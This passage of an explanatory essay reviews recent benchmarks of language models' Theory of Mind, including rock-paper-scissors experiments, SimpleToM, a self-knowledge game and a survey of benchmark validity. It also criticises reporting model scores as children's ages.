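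Computation matching also depends on how close a match has to be. No computer program works like a brain in every detail, and perhaps no two people predict Sally's search in quite the same way. But several of these models already share the process with us if it is described loosely, as "keeping track of what Sally saw". The comparison needs a level of description between these two, and psychologists have not agreed on one.

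## 2025 and 2026: new tests and narrower claims

Evaluators cannot check whether a model understands people the way people understand one another, because there is no agreed account of how people do it. They can still set more demanding tests of its behaviour, and several recent ones check whether a model that can say what someone believes also uses that information. Other researchers have examined what benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, can show about any ability.

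### An opponent who always plays rock

In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what someone else will do, from *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to what they do. Testers assume that a person who expects an opponent to play rock will play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue against assuming the same of a language model.

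In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win earns one point and a loss costs one. The researchers measure the model's regret, the points it missed by not playing the best reply:

regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible points − points won)

The table converts their figures into average points per round. A player that always wins averages 1, and one that chooses at random averages 0.

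| Player | Opponent's move predicted correctly | Points if it had acted on its predictions | Points it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 63.7% | 0.46 | 0.93 |

Llama-2 could predict its opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, but it played almost as if it couldn't, mixing the three moves nearly evenly. That is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent who might exploit any habit, but it makes no sense against one who has played rock fifty times in a row. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, won nearly every round but made poor predictions when asked. A model's prediction score therefore can't be used in place of its playing score, or vice versa.

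The last column less clearly measures Theory of Mind. The counting program, which only records moves and what they earned, beat every model except DeepSeek-R1. A low score is also ambiguous. When the researchers told Llama-3 70B what the opponent was about to play, it still averaged only 0.76 points. A player who knows that rock is coming but does not reliably choose paper has trouble with choosing a reply rather than with understanding the opponent. Riemer and colleagues attribute the trouble to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds, a task demand like those Bloom and German found in the Sally-Anne task.

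Newer models do better at this kind of game. Sohail and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 outperformed people at rock-paper-scissors, also used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round when it simply chose, and 27.8 when it first had to predict the employer's move and that prediction determined its choice. This gain alone doesn't show that Riemer's gap is closing, because a model can evidently earn more without predicting its opponent's moves better. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved under this procedure, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance.

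### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Psychologists define Theory of Mind to include using mental states to predict behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see inside the can.

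Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human checkers all approved. They tested 21 models on questions that a random guess would answer correctly half the time.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
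| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 nearly always answered correctly that a character like Mary did not know about a problem like the mould, but in about a third of the stories it predicted that the character would act as if she did. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they predict that Sally will look in the box. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions.

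The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look because the main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" to the first question scores 100%. This may be how Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, reached 91.8%. The test has no equivalent of a true-belief control, which would be a story in which Mary has opened the can. The third question has a similar weakness, because the right answer is always that the character acted reasonably. A model that tends to call buying mouldy food unreasonable, whatever the buyer knew, will score far below chance.

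A habit of saying "no" cannot explain the whole gap. When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on the second question and from 24.9% to 84.1% on the third, so it could use the information once the prompt stated it. Telling models to think step by step helped much less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at some length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away, but it did not address how he could know about the snake.

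### Failing to notice one's own ignorance

The definition of Theory of Mind also covers one's own mental states, which tests of language models have mostly left out. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a game that tests reasoning about both one's own and others' mental states. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. All four may see objects go in and out of containers in a room, and any of them may leave and miss something. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask another player about a container, tell another player what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point.

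If the teammate must answer, the model should tell him what is there if he has missed a switch, and pass if he already has the right answer. If the model itself must answer and has been out of the room while others stayed, it should ask. A model that always chose the same action would be right half the time.

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any part of the test. Some newer models matched the people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at judging whether their own knowledge might be out of date. When models could reason first, the best were nearly perfect at tracking what others knew, and several matched the people at judging their own knowledge.

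He then tested some of the models without reasoning on two easier versions. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but asked about a player's state of mind instead of asking for a move. The table shows the average scores.

| What the model has to judge | Choosing a move | Choosing a move, with states of mind listed | Answering a question |
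|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (what he falsely believes) |

The last row gives a reason for caution about the Sally-Anne task. Models correctly stated the teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time but were much worse at deciding whether he needed help. They had difficulty with true belief, as many five-year-olds do, and mostly told him the answer even when he already had it right.

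The result about self-knowledge needs more caution because of the scoring. A player who asks and then answers correctly ends up with half a point, while one who passes gets a full point if nothing has changed. Asking therefore improves the expected score only if the player thinks it more likely than not that someone has switched the object, and the rules give no odds. A model that left a stapler in the bag and expected it to stay there could reasonably pass. The scores in the right-hand column do not depend on the points, and 61.5% is still poor, so the weakness is probably real, but I would not put much weight on its size. The results from the ten people Ackerman recruited through chat groups on AI alignment show that the game is playable, but not how well people in general play it.

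### What 445 benchmarks measured

Benchmarks for other capacities have these problems too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the articles and checked whether each gave grounds for treating its scores as a measure of the construct it named.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the articles had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. About a third compared models with people, and a similar share compared the benchmark with similar ones. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether one model's lead over another was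 due to chance. Reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies them to a false-belief test.

| Recommendation | For a false-belief test |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say "predicting a search from a false belief", and list what this leaves out |
| Measure only that | Check separately that the model can follow the story |
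| Choose representative items | Include lies, labels and hearsay as well as moved objects |
| Admit the limits of reused material | Report scores on old and new stories side by side |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some stories secret |
| Use statistics | Give a margin of error for every score |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from beliefs or from something else |
| Justify the test's validity | Explain why these stories bear on Theory of Mind at all |

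Bean and colleagues first recommend a "precise and operational definition". They also want researchers to state what the definition excludes and to defend the choice of task. Neither request would make sense if the task were the meaning of the term, so they don't seem to be using "operational" in Bridgman's sense.

Their sample ends in 2024, so it cannot show whether practice has improved since. The newer Theory of Mind tests are better in some respects. Gu and colleagues give a margin of error for every score, and Ackerman ran controls to find out why models failed. Riemer's distinction has also spread. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* has a section on the "literal–functional gap", and *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites a benchmark for "functional theory of mind" in embodied agents. Yet SimpleToM has no story in which the character knows the key fact, so a fixed rule can succeed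 on it, a flaw researchers criticised in the first machine tests seven years earlier.

### Still nine years old

Some authors still read models' scores as stages of child development. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, write that "LLMs have reached key developmental benchmarks in structured ToM tasks". Their results table puts GPT-3.5 at the "9-yr-old level" and GPT-4 at the "6-7 yr-old level".

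The two ages in the table come from incompatible measurements. The first is from Kosinski's preprint and the second is from his published study, which added controls and stricter scoring. The table doesn't note this difference, so the older and weaker model appears to be two or three years ahead. In the published study, that same model, GPT-3.5, performed below three-year-olds.

Li and colleagues go on to describe Riemer's criticism, and they warn that structured tasks "may overstate the robustness" of models' social reasoning. But their survey is about using language models to assess people's personality and mental health, and they rely on the models' Theory of Mind scores as part of the basis for doing so, even though understanding a false-belief story is very different from understanding a patient's account of their own life.

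Rivière and colleagues also study development, by following models through training, but they make a smaller claim. They take no strong view on whether the false-belief task measures Theory of Mind, and use it as an index of "mental state sensitivity", meaning that a model's answer changes with what a character has seen. They can therefore report that the answers also change with the word "thinks" without deciding whether the model has lost or gained an ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) draws on Cronbach and Meehl for the thesis stated in its title.

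### Names, rankings and ages

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may mislead himself and others. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it something like G0034 and see whether he could still persuade anyone that it understood anything.

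The same mistake is easy to make with benchmarks that have "ToM" in their names. One of the best known is ToMBench (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). A report that GPT-4 scored 75% on ToMBench seems to show how much Theory of Mind it has. If the benchmark were called G0034, the person reporting the score would have to explain that it consists of multiple-choice questions about short social stories, and the listener could then ask which stories.

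Leaderboards, which rank models by score, add to the pressure because they work best with one number per model. GPT-5's average on SimpleToM is 67.7%, which hides the gap between scores of 98.5% and 40.0% that the benchmark was built to reveal. Developers also have a reason to raise whatever number people are watching. Bean and colleagues point out that once a benchmark is popular, new techniques come to suit it in particular, even if every developer acts in good faith. Scores on the benchmark may then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

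Reporting a language model's score as a child's age can mislead readers. The shorthand is tempting because few readers know what 75% on Kosinski's tasks amounts to, but most know what a six-year-old is like. They will therefore also think of everything else a six-year-old can do, such as noticing that a friend is upset, even though the test covered none of it.

### Rewriting a headline

Kosinski's 2024 study supports a narrower claim than "GPT-4 has the Theory of Mind of a six-year-old", which is how a newspaper might report it.

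| What a reader needs to know | What the study provides |
|---|---|
| Items | 40 written tasks modelled on the Smarties and Sally-Anne tasks |
| Controls | True-belief versions of every story, and reversed versions of them all |
| Score | All 16 prompts correct in 30 of the 40 tasks |
| Human baseline | Earlier studies of children, with other stories and easier scoring |
| Not tested | Wishes and feelings, or whether the model would act on what it inferred |

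A supported version would read:

The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 30 of 40 written false-belief tasks, each of which included matching stories where the character was not mistaken. The studies of children used for comparison had different stories and scoring, so the model's score does not correspond to an age. The study did not test whether the model understands wishes or feelings, or whether it would use someone's belief to decide what to do.

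The longer version is duller, but an editor can still shorten it to "ChatGPT-4 solves three-quarters of false-belief tasks". It also makes clear that defending the original headline would require giving children the same 40 tasks, scoring them in the same way, and testing what else six-year-olds understand about people.

### Do more tasks help?

One response to narrow tests is to build broader ones. ToMBench has 2,860 questions covering eight tasks and 31 abilities, including hints, lies, persuasion and mixed emotions. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with more than 8,000 items in 46 kinds of task. A sceptic can object that if passing one task is not the same as having Theory of Mind, it is hard to see why passing 46 should be.

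Parts of ToMBench support the sceptic's case. Chen and colleagues say that abilities matter and tasks are only the means, citing Quesque and Rossetti, who had asked whether such tasks require Theory of Mind at all. But one of the eight tasks includes a question about how many goalkeepers there are in a team of 18 if "almost 1/3" of the players are goalkeepers, and Chen and colleagues attribute models' poor results on this task partly to weak mathematics. Some of the 31 abilities have only 20 questions each, so a model that gets 15 of 20 right has a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 percentage points. Chen and colleagues hold that failing even one task implies the absence of a general Theory of Mind, although the 20 graduate students who took the test averaged only 85.4%.

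The benchmark's breadth was still useful. GPT-4 trailed the students by ten percentage points overall but outscored them on the false-belief questions, so a benchmark made up only of false-belief stories would have ranked it above them.

The better reply to the sceptic is that the number of tasks matters less than how their scores are related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's standard to benchmarks, so that tests of the same ability should agree more with one another than with tests of other abilities. The simplest statistical model behind this idea treats each score as a mixture:

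score = weight × shared ability + something particular to the test + random error

Researchers cannot separate the three parts of a score using one task, but with 46 tasks they can estimate how much of each score comes from the shared part.

However, scores on different tests can easily correlate across language models. As with Kosinski's two kinds of task, a strong correlation between scores on hints and false beliefs across 22 models may reflect only that some models are better overall. A lack of correlation can also mislead. Ackerman found that self-knowledge, unlike the other skills, correlated with nothing else among models that answered without reasoning, but nearly all of these models scored close to chance on it, so their scores varied too little to show much correlation.

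The broad batteries mostly lack matched questions that have nothing to do with minds. Zaitchik's photograph task, which Sahin and colleagues adapted for Qwen, is an example of such a control. Pairing every belief story in ToMBench with a story about an outdated photograph or map would probably be more useful than testing another 31 abilities, because it would show whether a model's failures or successes have anything to do with people.
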